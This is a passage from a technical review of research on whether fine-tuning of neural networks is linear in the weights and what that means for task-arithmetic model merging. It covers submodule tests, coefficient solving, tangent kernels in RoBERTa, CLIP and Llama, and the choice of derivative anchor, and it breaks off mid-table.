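Dai and colleagues ran the data through the pre-trained model once and recorded the features at every position. They then used these features as inputs to the pre-trained, fine-tuned and merged versions of each submodule. When they tested layer 20, for example, its input came from 19 pre-trained layers, whereas in an actual fine-tuned model it would come from 19 fine-tuned layers.

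Fixing the input is a reasonable way to isolate a layer. The skip connection then contributes the same amount to every version of the output, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from another and can't make the layer look more linear than it is. But fixing the input also removes both problems in the two-module argument, because h stays at h0. Submodule scores therefore leave out the errors that build up through the layers, which whole-model scores include.

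Zhou and colleagues ran the entire merged network in their layer-by-layer tests on image models, so their results did include these errors. A good result "at every layer" therefore means more in their experiments than here, although they used raw cosines, which are a more lenient measure.

Dividing a network into small enough pieces will also make each piece look linear. A single weight matrix W turns a fixed input x into Wx, which is exactly linear in W. Every matrix in a transformer would therefore score 0 if tested alone with a fixed input, however nonlinear the whole network was. The low scores for attention blocks are more informative because each block contains four matrices and a softmax, but they don't measure how the blocks behave together.

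Merging experiments suggest that the inputs matter a lot. RegMean, an older method, merges one matrix at a time. For each position in the network, it finds the matrix whose outputs best match those of the fine-tuned matrices, using inputs recorded from the separate fine-tuned models. Each matrix is exactly linear, but the method doesn't account for how merging the earlier layers changes the inputs to the later ones.

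Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, changed this by merging from the first layer upwards and recomputing the inputs to each next layer using the layers already merged. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, RegMean kept 66.0% of the separate models' accuracy and their method kept 91.7%. On six language tasks with Llama-3-8B, the figures were 87.6% and 99.6%.

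Buzzega and colleagues also gave more weight to tasks they judged more sensitive to errors, which may explain some of this improvement. But shifting inputs plausibly explain much of it, and no test with fixed inputs would have revealed the problem. Dai and colleagues suggest a similar layer-by-layer procedure as future work.

### Solving for the merging coefficients

Dai and colleagues also used submodule linearity to merge models, which tests the assumption in practice. Task arithmetic usually applies one coefficient to every task vector, and people choose it by trying several values. Giving each of 64 submodules its own coefficient, with ten values to try for each, would produce 10⁶⁴ combinations. If the submodules are linear, a formula gives the best coefficients directly.

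The aim is for a merged submodule to behave like the mathematics model's submodule on mathematics inputs, like the coding model's on coding inputs, and so on. If the effects of the task vectors add, the merged submodule's error on an input x from task t is

α1Δf1(x) + … + αTΔfT(x) − Δft(x)

The squared error is quadratic in the coefficients, so minimising it only requires solving a small system of linear equations, Aα = b, where

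A_jk = the sum over tasks t of the average of Δfj(x)·Δfk(x) on task t's inputs

b_j = the sum over tasks t of the average of Δfj(x)·Δft(x) on task t's inputs

Suppose there are two tasks, and each task vector changes the features by a length of 1 on its own task's inputs and by a length of r on the other's. If the two changes are at right angles, both coefficients are 1/(1 + r²). When r = 0, the task vectors don't interfere, and the formula adds both at full strength. When r = 1, each task vector changes the features as much on the other task's inputs as on its own, and both coefficients are ½, which is plain averaging.

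The calculation needs no training. Dai and colleagues used 30 samples per task, though three worked about as well when they merged all three Llama-2-7B models. They also rescaled each sample's contribution because the feature deltas were much longer on some tasks than on others.

They then solved for the coefficients at several levels: one set for the whole model, one for each layer, one for each attention block and MLP, and one for each head and MLP. The table shows the merged models' average benchmark scores. The task arithmetic score is the best result from ten possible coefficients.

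| Model and tasks | Task arithmetic | Whole model | Layers | Attention/MLP | Heads/MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths + coding | 27.45 | 28.34 | 27.18 | 27.33 | 13.08 |
| 7B, maths + translation | 54.65 | 13.38 | 49.79 | 55.86 | 14.17 |
| 7B, coding + translation | 51.11 | 46.51 | 50.64 | 49.80 | 41.14 |
| 7B, all three | 39.59 | 35.95 | 42.68 | 42.88 | 8.16 |
| 13B, maths + coding | 34.60 | 31.27 | 34.47 | 35.11 | 12.91 |
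| 13B, maths + translation | 64.72 | 18.90 | 66.08 | 66.11 | 30.17 |
| 13B, coding + translation | 53.22 | 15.75 | 52.42 | 52.51 | 13.71 |
| 13B, all three | 48.24 | 50.68 | 50.80 | 51.05 | 22.59 |

For mathematics and translation, solving for the whole model worked very badly, while solving for attention blocks and MLPs worked well. This is the clearest practical support for the idea that the parts are more linear than the whole. But solving for the whole model gave the best result for mathematics and coding on the 7B model, and nearly matched the best result for three tasks on the 13B model.

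The advantage over ordinary task arithmetic is smaller. Attention/MLP solving did better in five of the eight rows, by up to 3.3 points, and worse in the other three. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the two methods were within 0.7 points on every combination of tasks. Task arithmetic worked very well on that model, even though the model had the worst whole-model Non-linearity Score. With all three task vectors, task arithmetic averaged 76.9, compared with 72.6 for the separate fine-tuned models. So a high score for the whole model doesn't mean that merging will fail.

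Attention/MLP solving looks better as the number of tasks grows. With five tasks on Llama-2-7B, it averaged 54.9 and task arithmetic averaged 46.7. But it used 320 coefficients (five for each of 64 submodules), and task arithmetic used one. Some of the improvement might come from giving each task its own coefficient, which would help even if the submodules were no more linear than the whole model. A search over one coefficient per task for the whole model would be a better comparison.

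### Coefficients outside the tested range

Dai and colleagues attribute the failures of whole-model solving to a lack of linearity. That is probably right, but the coefficients show that these merges were a very demanding test. These are the whole-model solutions from one of the three repeats of each experiment:

| Tasks | 7B coefficients | 7B average score | 13B coefficients | 13B average score |
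|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths + coding | 0.85, 0.26 | 28.34 | 1.04, 0.13 | 31.27 |
| Maths + translation | 3.43, −1.54 | 13.38 | −1.08, 1.65 | 18.90 |
| Coding + translation | 0.24, 0.88 | 46.51 | −0.46, 1.92 | 15.75 |
| All three | 0.76, 0.48, −0.18 | 35.95 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.06 | 50.68 |

The three merges that collapsed are the ones with coefficients far outside the range 0 to 1. On the 13B model, for example, the solution for mathematics and translation subtracted the mathematics task vector at slightly more than full strength, and the merged model solved 0.2% of the mathematics problems.

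Such coefficients can be correct if the network is linear. Suppose both task vectors move the features in the same direction. On mathematics inputs, the mathematics vector moves them by 1 and the translation vector by 1.5. On translation inputs, the mathematics vector moves them by 0.5 and the translation vector by 1. With coefficients of −2 for the mathematics vector and 2 for the translation vector, the merged features move by −2 + 3 = 1 on mathematics inputs and by −1 + 2 = 1 on translation inputs, the same as each task's own vector produces on its own inputs. For this merge to work in a real network, the network would have to stay linear when the mathematics vector is reversed and both vectors are doubled.

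So the collapses are good evidence that Llama-2 is not linear that far from the pre-trained weights, but much weaker evidence about coefficients between 0 and 1, the range that path linearity covers and most merging uses. Solving again with the whole-model coefficients limited to that range would make the comparison with submodules fairer.

### Heads that look linear but don't merge

Linearity in the submodules is not enough for a good merge. Solving for each attention head separately gave the worst result in six of the eight rows, even though individual heads also tested as linear and so should have worked at least as well as whole attention blocks. With all three tasks on the 7B model, the model merged head by head scored 0 on both mathematics and coding.

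Dai and colleagues offer a conjecture about why. Interpretability research suggests that different heads do different jobs, and fine-tuning on different tasks may give the same head different jobs. The formula then calculates a compromise between those jobs. Linearity would make that calculation easy, but the resulting head may do none of the jobs properly.

The results also varied widely between repeats that differed only in their samples. For mathematics and coding on the 13B model, the average was 12.9 with a standard deviation of 15.6. Unstable coefficients might explain this variation more easily than conflicting jobs, which would be present in every repeat. The 7B model has 1,024 heads, each with its own small system of equations, and a few extreme solutions like those in the whole-model merges could ruin the result.

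## Does the tangent at the pre-trained weights predict the fine-tuned model?

The tangent model at θ0 predicts fine-tuning well for some tasks on a small language model and poorly for CLIP's image models. For language models with billions of weights, most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually measured whether the kernel stays similar during training instead of checking the tangent model's predictions.

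### Kernel behaviour in a small language model

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether neural tangent kernel theory describes the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights and learned by filling in blanks in text. They say that training shows "kernel behaviour" if it meets two conditions at every step t:

1. Linearization: f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_{t−1}) ≈ ∇f(x; θ_{t−1})·(θ_t − θ_{t−1})
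2. Fixed features: ∇f(x; θ_t) ≈ ∇f(x; θ0)

Any smooth network meets the first condition if the steps are small enough. The second is much more demanding. If it also holds, we can replace the gradient at each step with the gradient at θ0, and the steps add up to a total change of ∇f(x; θ0)·τ, which is tangent linearity.

Whether the gradients stay fixed seems to depend on how the task is presented. One way to classify film reviews with RoBERTa is to attach a new final layer and train the whole network. Another is to add the prompt "It was ___." after each review and compare the logits for "great" and "terrible". The prompt turns the task into filling in a blank, which the model can already do.

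Malladi and colleagues prove that prompted fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width, if the pre-trained model's errors on the task vanish in that limit. A model with a randomly initialised final layer can't meet this condition, because it makes errors however wide it is. The result resembles the argument about κ in the second section, where the weights change very little when the model has little left to learn.

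They checked this assumption by comparing RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large before any fine-tuning. The average error signal (the derivative of the loss with respect to the output) fell on four of nine tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but the results give the assumption little support.

### Fourteen tasks with few examples

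The main experiments used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and five random samples of examples for each. Malladi and colleagues made three measurements:

- They trained a kernel model, which is equivalent to training inside the tangent model. It passed if it reached at least 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.
- They put the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning into the tangent model. It passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement over the pre-trained model.
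- They compared the kernels before and after fine-tuning. These passed if the average relative change in an entry was below 2.

The kernel model consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. That count depends on the criterion, since the kernel model came within 10% of fine-tuning at both dataset sizes on only ten tasks. Only eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. Five consistently failed to show it: TREC (classifying questions by type), MPQA (classifying phrases as positive or negative), and MNLI, SNLI and QNLI, which all concern how two sentences relate.

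Of the three measurements, only the second tests tangent linearity directly. Here are its results for seven tasks with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Pre-trained | Tangent model | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR, product reviews | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 104% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR, film reviews | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
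| SST-5, film reviews in five grades | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI, does the text answer the question? | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI, does one sentence follow from another? | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI, the same question for image captions | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

For simple reviews, the tangent model is about as accurate as the fine-tuned model. On MNLI and SNLI with 16 examples per class, the tangent model was less accurate than the pre-trained model (43.6% and 47.2%), even though the same weight changes made the real network considerably more accurate.

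The threshold for the third measurement is so lenient that a kernel would pass even if every entry fell to zero, which is a relative change of 1. On SST-2, where the tangent model did well, the average relative change was still 0.39 with 16 examples per class and 0.66 with 64, so the kernel was far from constant. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

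### Prompts, learning rates and more data

The kernel model depended on the prompt much more than fine-tuning did. With 64 examples per class on SST-2, replacing the prompt with a new final layer lowered the kernel model's score from 89.2% to 77.7% and fine-tuning's from 89.7% to 85.6%. In another experiment, with 16 examples per class, removing the words "It was" from the prompt and leaving only the blank lowered the kernel model's score from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning still reached 88.1%.

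Malladi and colleagues suggest that the kernel model failed on some tasks because their prompts were unnatural. The MNLI prompt, for example, puts "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. But this doesn't fully explain the pattern. The pre-trained model was well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel model did badly, and near chance on QNLI and RTE, where the kernel model did reasonably well.

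A kernel model can solve a task even if fine-tuning does not behave like a kernel model. This happened on AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, when the model was fine-tuned with Adam, a standard optimiser. A nearly linear solution existed, but fine-tuning found a different one. Malladi and colleagues think this was because their search for the best learning rate selected a higher one than the task needed.

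The gap between fine-tuning and the kernel model also grew with more data on some tasks. On MNLI it was 6 points with 16 examples per class, 8 with 64 and 11 with 512. On SST-2 it never exceeded 1 point. Much practical fine-tuning uses far more data than this, so the tangent approximation may be less accurate in practice than in these results.

They also prove that LoRA barely changes the kernel if its rank is high enough. When LoRA training starts, one of its two matrices is random and the other is zero, so its gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. This projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients that make up the kernel. This extends their results to LoRA only on tasks where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour.

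### CLIP models in the tangent space

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CLIP's vision transformers. They fine-tuned three models on each of eight image tasks for 2,000 steps of 128 images each. They put each task vector into the tangent model at θ0, without further training, and measured the tangent model's accuracy. They also added all eight task vectors together in both the real network and the tangent model.

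They give the single-task accuracies only as plots, but for the merged models they list the accuracy and the average share of single-task accuracy that merging preserved. Dividing the accuracy by this share gives a rough estimate of the average single-task accuracy. The estimate could be off by several points because averaging the ratios for each task generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

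| Model | Pre-trained | One task, real network (estimate) | One task, tangent model (estimate) | Eight tasks added, real network | Eight tasks added, tangent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 93% | 70% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 94% | 76% | 75.5% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 96% | 84% | 85.1% | 75.2% |

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the single-task gap the "non-linear advantage". By these estimates, it is about 24 points for the smallest model and 12 for the largest. The classifier rescales every image's features to the same length before comparing them with the text, so the tangent model's errors must come from the direction of its features.

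They suggest that the gap narrows because a larger model has more weights, so each one can move less. That may be part of the explanation, but ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights and differ mainly in the size of their image patches. The larger models were also more accurate before fine-tuning, so they had less to learn.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour on most of their tasks, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that CLIP models do not fine-tune in the linear regime. Much of this disagreement comes from their different criteria. By the estimates above, CLIP's tangent models recovered roughly 47%, 54% and 61% of the single-task improvement. Two of the three would pass Malladi and colleagues' 50% threshold, though the estimates are too rough to be sure. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues wanted the tangent model to perform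 similarly to the actual fine-tuned model, and the RoBERTa result for SST-5 would probably fail that test.

The experiments also differ in the type of model, the type of data and the amount of training. Neither study varied these one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. Both studies measured accuracy. A difference in accuracy shows that the tangent model's logits differ from the fine-tuned model's, but two models can have the same accuracy with different logits.

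Wortsman and colleagues had suggested that combining CLIP models' weights works because fine-tuning stays in the linear regime. The post-hoc test is strong evidence against this explanation, but not against path linearity.

### Weight disentanglement

The nonlinear part of the network also contributes to task arithmetic. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight task vectors, the tangent version of ViT-B/32 was 14 points less accurate than the real network, even though they chose the best merging coefficient separately for the two models.

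They argue that what task arithmetic needs is weight disentanglement. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that these sets don't overlap. A network is weight-disentangled if

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = g0(x) + g1(x; α1τ1) + … + gT(x; αTτT)

where each g_t is zero outside D_t, and g0 is zero on every task's inputs. On an image of a car, for instance, the merged model gives exactly the same output as a model with only the car task vector added. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, it gives the pre-trained output.

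This is almost a definition of successful task arithmetic, so task arithmetic requires it almost by definition. The definition is useful because it distinguishes success from linearity. Suppose a network starts from weights (0, 0) and outputs a² on car images and b³ on handwritten digits. If one task changes only a and the other changes only b, the tasks never interfere, although neither output is linear in the weights. A network that outputs a + b on every image is exactly linear, but each task vector changes the outputs on the other task.

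In their experiments, ViT-B/32 models trained from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as before training. Models trained inside the tangent space, which are exactly linear in their weights, averaged 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after adding. So linearity isn't enough to make task arithmetic work, and the disentanglement apparently comes from pre-training.

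To measure disentanglement for two tasks, they count how often adding the second task vector changes the predicted class:

ξ(α1, α2) = share of task 1 inputs where θ0 + α1τ1 and θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2 disagree + share of task 2 inputs where θ0 + α2τ2 and θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2 disagree

On CLIP, this error was small near θ0 and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. It stayed small over a wider region for the tangent models, which also kept more of their single-task accuracy after merging (82% compared with 76% for ViT-B/32). Subtracting a task vector from ViT-B/32 to make it forget a task reduced accuracy on that task to 14.8% in the tangent model and 24.0% in the real network, with similar ImageNet accuracy in both. The tangent model is therefore easier to edit, although it predicts the real network poorly.

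But part of its advantage in ξ could be an artefact. The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so a model whose outputs barely change with any task vector will also score well.

The kernel may explain why tasks can stay separate in the tangent model. Training on one input doesn't change the model's output on another if their gradients are orthogonal. In CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the kernel patterns used to learn a satellite-image task were concentrated on satellite images and much weaker on photos of cars.

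### Is the kernel stable in larger language models?

Two recent papers check whether the kernel changes while a language model with about eight billion weights trains. They compare the kernel matrices K0 and K1, from before and after training, with a cosine:

cos(K0, K1) = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (‖K0‖·‖K1‖)

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report cosines above 0.99 throughout LoRA training of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on a financial task. They use the initial kernel to choose extra training data, though they acknowledge that the kernel is not strictly constant. They call a model "NTK-like" if the cosine stays at or above 1 − ε, and prove that such a model's training follows the initial kernel at a varying speed, up to an error term.

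This error is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the largest change that the size of the initial kernel would allow. For a cosine of 0.99, that is about 14% of that change. The kernel acts much more strongly in some directions than in others, so in a weak direction an error of this size can be larger than the change the initial kernel predicts.

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) study a way to save memory by computing gradients through only some of the tokens. Their theory assumes that training is lazy, so they tested this assumption on Llama-3-8B. After training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average change in every group of weight matrices was below 1.1% of the matrices' size, and the kernel cosines ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the cosines ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and nearly all the change came in the first of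 four epochs.

Kowsher and Chen say that small weight changes are only indirect evidence, and they don't claim that training is exactly lazy. A rough calculation supports their caution. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers changes by 1% of its size, and the change is spread randomly over all the entries, the matrix's output changes by about 1%. If the same change is concentrated in a single direction, the output changes by about 64% for an input that points that way. Fine-tuning probably falls somewhere in between.

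Their kernels also appear to be inner products of hidden features, not of gradients, so the cosine measures how much the features changed rather than whether they changed linearly. If a network were exactly linear in its weights, its gradients would stay fixed while its features moved, so this cosine could fall even though the tangent model was perfect.

### Why a high kernel cosine is weak evidence

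Even with gradient kernels, a cosine near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. If g_i and h_i are the gradients for input i before and after training, the cosine's numerator is ‖Σ_i g_i h_iᵀ‖², a squared length, so the cosine is never negative. It can also be high for unrelated networks. If each network's gradients have equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, both kernels are close to multiples of the identity matrix, and their cosine is close to 1.

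A large value shared by all kernel entries can also keep the cosine high when the kernel has changed substantially. Suppose the inputs are 100 reviews, half of films and half of restaurants, with each half split evenly between positive and negative. Before training, the kernel entry is 1.1 for two reviews on the same topic and 0.9 otherwise. After training, it is 1.1 for two reviews with the same sentiment and 0.9 otherwise. The kernel now groups reviews by sentiment instead of topic, but the cosine between the two kernels is 1/1.01, or about 0.990. If we subtract the shared value of 1 from every entry in both kernels, the cosine is 0.

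Such shared components are plausible in real models. Kowsher and Chen divided the sum of each kernel's eigenvalues by the largest eigenvalue and got values from 1.5 to 5.2. When this ratio is 1.5, a single direction accounts for at least 80% of the kernel's squared size, so the cosine mostly measures whether that direction has changed.

The cosine also doesn't measure changes in the kernel's scale. A network that outputs w²x has the kernel 4w²xx′, so changing w multiplies every entry by the same number and the cosine stays at 1. The tangent model can still be far off for such a network, as the first section showed. A cosine above 0.99 is also consistent with the large relative changes that Malladi and colleagues measured in RoBERTa's kernel. If every entry grew by half, their measure would be 0.5 and the cosine would still be 1.

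The two recent papers used different kernels, tasks and training methods, so the 0.99 in one and the 0.92 in the other are not comparable and don't conflict. Both results are also consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that whole language models follow a curved path between their pre-trained and fine-tuned weights.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves less than its title could suggest. It bounds the difference between a fine-tuned model and a separately trained tangent model, but only when training includes a penalty for moving away from θ0. It cites Malladi and colleagues' results as evidence that fine-tuning is not always linear without this penalty.

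Putting τ into the tangent model and comparing its logits with the fine-tuned model's would be a direct test, and would settle more than any of these kernel measurements. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that running a tangent model takes two to three times as long as running the network, so the test should be feasible even for a model with eight billion weights.

### When a rough prediction is enough

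Some methods only need the tangent model to be more accurate for the right answer than for the wrong ones. *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) uses it to identify which of several candidate models a given model was fine-tuned from. For each candidate, the method puts the weight difference between the candidate and the fine-tuned model into the candidate's tangent model, then compares the predicted outputs with the fine-tuned model's actual outputs. It selects the candidate with the closest prediction.

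The weight difference between the fine-tuned model and its true parent came from training that followed the parent's gradients. The difference from an unrelated candidate has no such connection to that candidate's gradients, so the tangent prediction should be much worse. The method works as long as the true parent's error is smaller than the other candidates' errors, even if it is large.

Yu and Wang also multiply the predicted change by an adjustable factor, because not every model fits the kernel theory well. The factor can correct a prediction that has the right direction but the wrong length. They found that a classifier trained to recognise parent models from weights and features was more accurate than the tangent method.

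## Does it matter where the derivative is taken?

The choice matters a great deal for predicting how one task's vector will affect another task's model. Hidekel and Raviv compared derivatives at different weights of CLIP's image models. The derivative at the model that receives the new task vector predicted the direction of the change in its outputs well, while the derivative at the pre-trained weights predicted a nearly unrelated direction. The change was usually small, so this is a large relative error in a small effect.

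### Two forecasts of one change

Let θA = θ0 + τA be the model fine-tuned on task A, and suppose someone adds task B's vector to it at strength α. On one of A's inputs, the logits change by

f(x; θA + ατB) − f(x; θA)

One Jacobian-vector product is enough for a forecast of this change, and it can use either of two anchors:

αJ(x; θA)τB, with the derivative at the receiving model, or

αJ(x; θ0)τB, with the derivative at the pre-trained weights

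The pre-trained weights, θ0, are the more convenient place to take the derivative, because all the tasks share them. For example, *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) uses the derivative at θ0 to penalise task vectors that would disturb other tasks. Its formula for the disturbance is exact for a linearised model, which has the same Jacobian at every setting of the weights. In an ordinary network, forecasts based on derivatives taken at different weights can differ.

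Hidekel and Raviv fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on six tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), satellite images (EuroSAT), textures (DTD) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Each model can receive the vectors of the other five, which makes 30 ordered pairs. They repeated the fine-tuning to get six independent sets of models. For each pair, they joined the logit changes on 256 of A's images into one vector and computed its cosine with each forecast. This is a delta cosine, so the pre-trained outputs can't inflate it.

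At α = 0.2, the average cosine was 0.949 with the derivative at θA and 0.122 with the derivative at θ0. Both averages barely varied between the six sets. Even if we rescale each forecast to the length that minimizes its error, a cosine of 0.949 leaves an error of about 31% of the actual change, and a cosine of 0.122 leaves 99%. The forecast from θ0 is therefore hardly better than predicting no change. Individual pairs varied much more than the averages. The worst pair had a cosine of 0.296 at θA and −0.719 at θ0, where the forecast pointed mostly opposite to the actual change.

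Reducing α improves the forecast from θA but not the one from θ0. As α fell from 1 to 0.2, the cosine at θA rose from 0.74 to 0.95, while the cosine at θ0 stayed between 0.11 and 0.12. The forecast from θA is a Taylor expansion at the point where the step begins, so its cosine must approach 1 as the step shrinks, which isn't guaranteed when the derivative is taken elsewhere.

### The curvature that couples two task vectors

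The disagreement between the two derivatives turns out to measure a failure of additivity across tasks. Take a single output with gradient g(θ) and Hessian H(θ). Its slope along τB is g(θ)·τB, and moving from θ0 to θA changes this slope by

g(θA)·τB − g(θ0)·τB = ∫ τAᵀH(θ0 + sτA)τB ds, with s going from 0 to 1

If the Hessian is roughly constant along the path, the integral is approximately τAᵀHτB. This is the curvature that couples the two task vectors, or how much the slope along τB changes as the weights move along τA.

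Now compare the effect of adding ατB to model A with the effect of adding it to the pre-trained model. Additivity requires these to be equal, and the gap between them is

[f(θA + ατB) − f(θA)] − [f(θ0 + ατB) − f(θ0)]

For small α, each bracket is α times a slope, so the gap is α times the difference between the slopes, or approximately ατAᵀHτB. In the two-weight network of the first section, the difference between the slopes is c, the cross term that made additivity fail.

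Post-hoc linearisation depends instead on τAᵀHτA, so it doesn't measure this coupling.

We can estimate the size of the coupling from measurements on the SVHN and GTSRB models. Fine-tuning left the derivative along τB at about 97% of its original length, but its cosine with the original derivative was only 0.11. The difference between the two derivatives is therefore about a third longer than the derivative at θA. So when we add a small multiple of τB, the error in the additive prediction for A's logits is larger than the effect itself.

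This qualifies the earlier point that small merging coefficients are safer. Reducing α shrinks the coupling error and the effect of τB together, so the relative error stays the same. Only reducing the coefficient on τA lowers the relative error, and it does so slowly. Hidekel and Raviv also tested receiving models that were part of the way from θ0 to θA. At 30% of the way, a typical strength in task arithmetic, the forecast from θ0 had a cosine of only 0.29.

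### How much the outputs change

Task arithmetic can work despite all this because a task vector usually has little effect on other tasks' inputs. The table shows how far off the predicted accuracy was, on average, in one set of models:

| Strength α | Error if we predict no change | Error of the forecast from θA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 points | 0.13 points |
| 0.4 | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |
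| 1.0 | 4.70 points | 2.38 points |

The middle column also gives the average size of the change in accuracy. At α = 0.2, adding τB moved accuracy by about a quarter of a point and changed the predicted class of 1% of images. In 17 of the 30 pairs, it changed no predictions. The low cosine at θ0 describes the direction of this small change, so a merge can still work well despite it.

The forecast from θA is more useful for individual images. At α = 0.2, it identified 82% of the images whose predicted class changed, and 79% of the images it flagged did change. A simpler rule, which flags images where the model was already nearly undecided, was right 57% of the time.

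The cosine between the task vectors themselves barely predicted the loss of accuracy. At α = 0.4, the loss in each pair had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast and 0.12 with the cosine between τA and τB. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged 190 pairs of CLIP models with five methods and found even weaker correlations between task-vector cosine and merged accuracy, from about 0 to 0.08.

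*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) gives a possible reason. If model A sits at a minimum of its own loss, that loss has no slope there, and adding ατB raises it by about ½α²τBᵀLτB, where L is the Hessian of A's loss. τA doesn't appear in this expression, so the angle between τA and τB doesn't matter. The angle can matter when a merge also scales down τA, but then the relevant angle depends on the curvature. However, curvature is not obviously a better guide in practice, because in Moayedikia's transformer experiments the curvature measure tracked the damage from merging no more closely than plain distance in the weights did.

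### Direction matters more than distance

Hidekel and Raviv tested whether θ0 is a bad anchor simply because it is far from θA. They took the derivative at nine different anchors and used each to forecast the same change, again at α = 0.2. Distances are multiples of the length of τA, and the third column gives the part of the displacement that lies along τA.

| Anchor | Distance from θA | Part along τA | Average cosine |
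|---|---|---|---|
| θA, the receiving model | 0 | 0 | 0.949 |
| A random step from θA | 1 | 0.00 | 0.945 |
| A longer random step | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.942 |
| A step along the other task vectors | 1 | 0.07 | 0.665 |
| A step towards a third fine-tuned model | 1 | 0.67 | 0.461 |
| A random step tilted 45° towards θ0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.352 |
| The third fine-tuned model | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.349 |
| θ0, the pre-trained weights | 1 | 1.00 | 0.122 |
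| θ0 plus a random step | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.116 |

Random anchors as far from the receiving model as θ0 did practically as well as the receiving model itself. How well an anchor did was almost perfectly rank-correlated with its displacement along τA (−0.98), but only weakly with its distance from the receiving model (−0.16).

The coupling formula helps explain why the random anchors work. Moving the anchor from θA by a displacement d changes the slope along τB by roughly dᵀHτB. A random d is spread over 88 million weights, and probably almost all of it lies in directions where the network has little curvature. The success of the random anchors is therefore stronger evidence that most directions are nearly flat than that a derivative remains valid far along a direction in which training moves the weights.

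The step along the other task vectors is an exception. It had almost no component along τA, but the cosine still fell by about 30%, presumably because those vectors also couple with τB. Displacement along τA therefore summarizes these nine anchors well, but the underlying cause is the curvature.

Distance along τA does matter. When the receiving model was 70%, 50% or 30% of the way from θ0 to θA, the derivative at θA predicted its changes with cosines of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.42. The derivative at the receiving model gave cosines of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.83. So a fine-tuned anchor is, in principle, no better than a pre-trained one. The derivative has to be taken at the model that will receive the update, or at a point that couples weakly with τB.

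### The derivative turns in the first few dozen steps

To find out when the derivative at θ0 stops being useful, Hidekel and Raviv saved checkpoints while fine-tuning on SVHN and GTSRB for 2,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured the angle between the derivative of the logits along a fixed τB and the same derivative at θ0.

The angle passed 45° after a median of 16 steps, and between steps 13 and 22 in all 30 runs. It settled by step 50 (6,400 images, at 128 per step), when the weights had covered only about a fifth of their final displacement. Over the same period, the forecast from θ0 got worse while the forecast from the current checkpoint kept improving. So the pre-trained tangent may be inaccurate even for a fine-tune that is short or moves the weights only a little.

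Two more models turned even sooner. The MNIST model passed 45° after about nine steps and the EuroSAT model after about 12. Their final angles were less consistent than this early timing, settling near 97° for MNIST and 75° for EuroSAT.

Derivatives along random directions rotated at the same rate, passing 45° at about step 18, so early fine-tuning seems to change the whole Jacobian, not just the parts where two tasks overlap. Fort and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained from scratch, whose kernels changed fastest in the first few epochs. The derivative also rotated smoothly along the straight line from θ0 to θA, so the effect doesn't depend on following the training path.

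Much of the evidence on larger language models relies on kernel cosines, which could miss a turn like this entirely. If all the gradients rotate together in weight space, the kernel stays the same, but the derivative along a fixed τB can change completely.

### From a small step to a complete merge

A complete merge moves the weights much further from θA than a fifth of one task vector does, so a single derivative is too inaccurate. Hidekel and Raviv merged the six models using task arithmetic, RegMean, TIES, and the recent Iso-C and Iso-CTS, which even out the strength of the merged change across directions. For each merged model θM, they predicted the change in each task's logits from the displacement Δ = θM − θA.

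| Derivatives used | Cosine, range over the five methods | Average accuracy error |
|---|---|---|
| One, at θA | 0.67 to 0.79 | 3.5 to 11.8 points |
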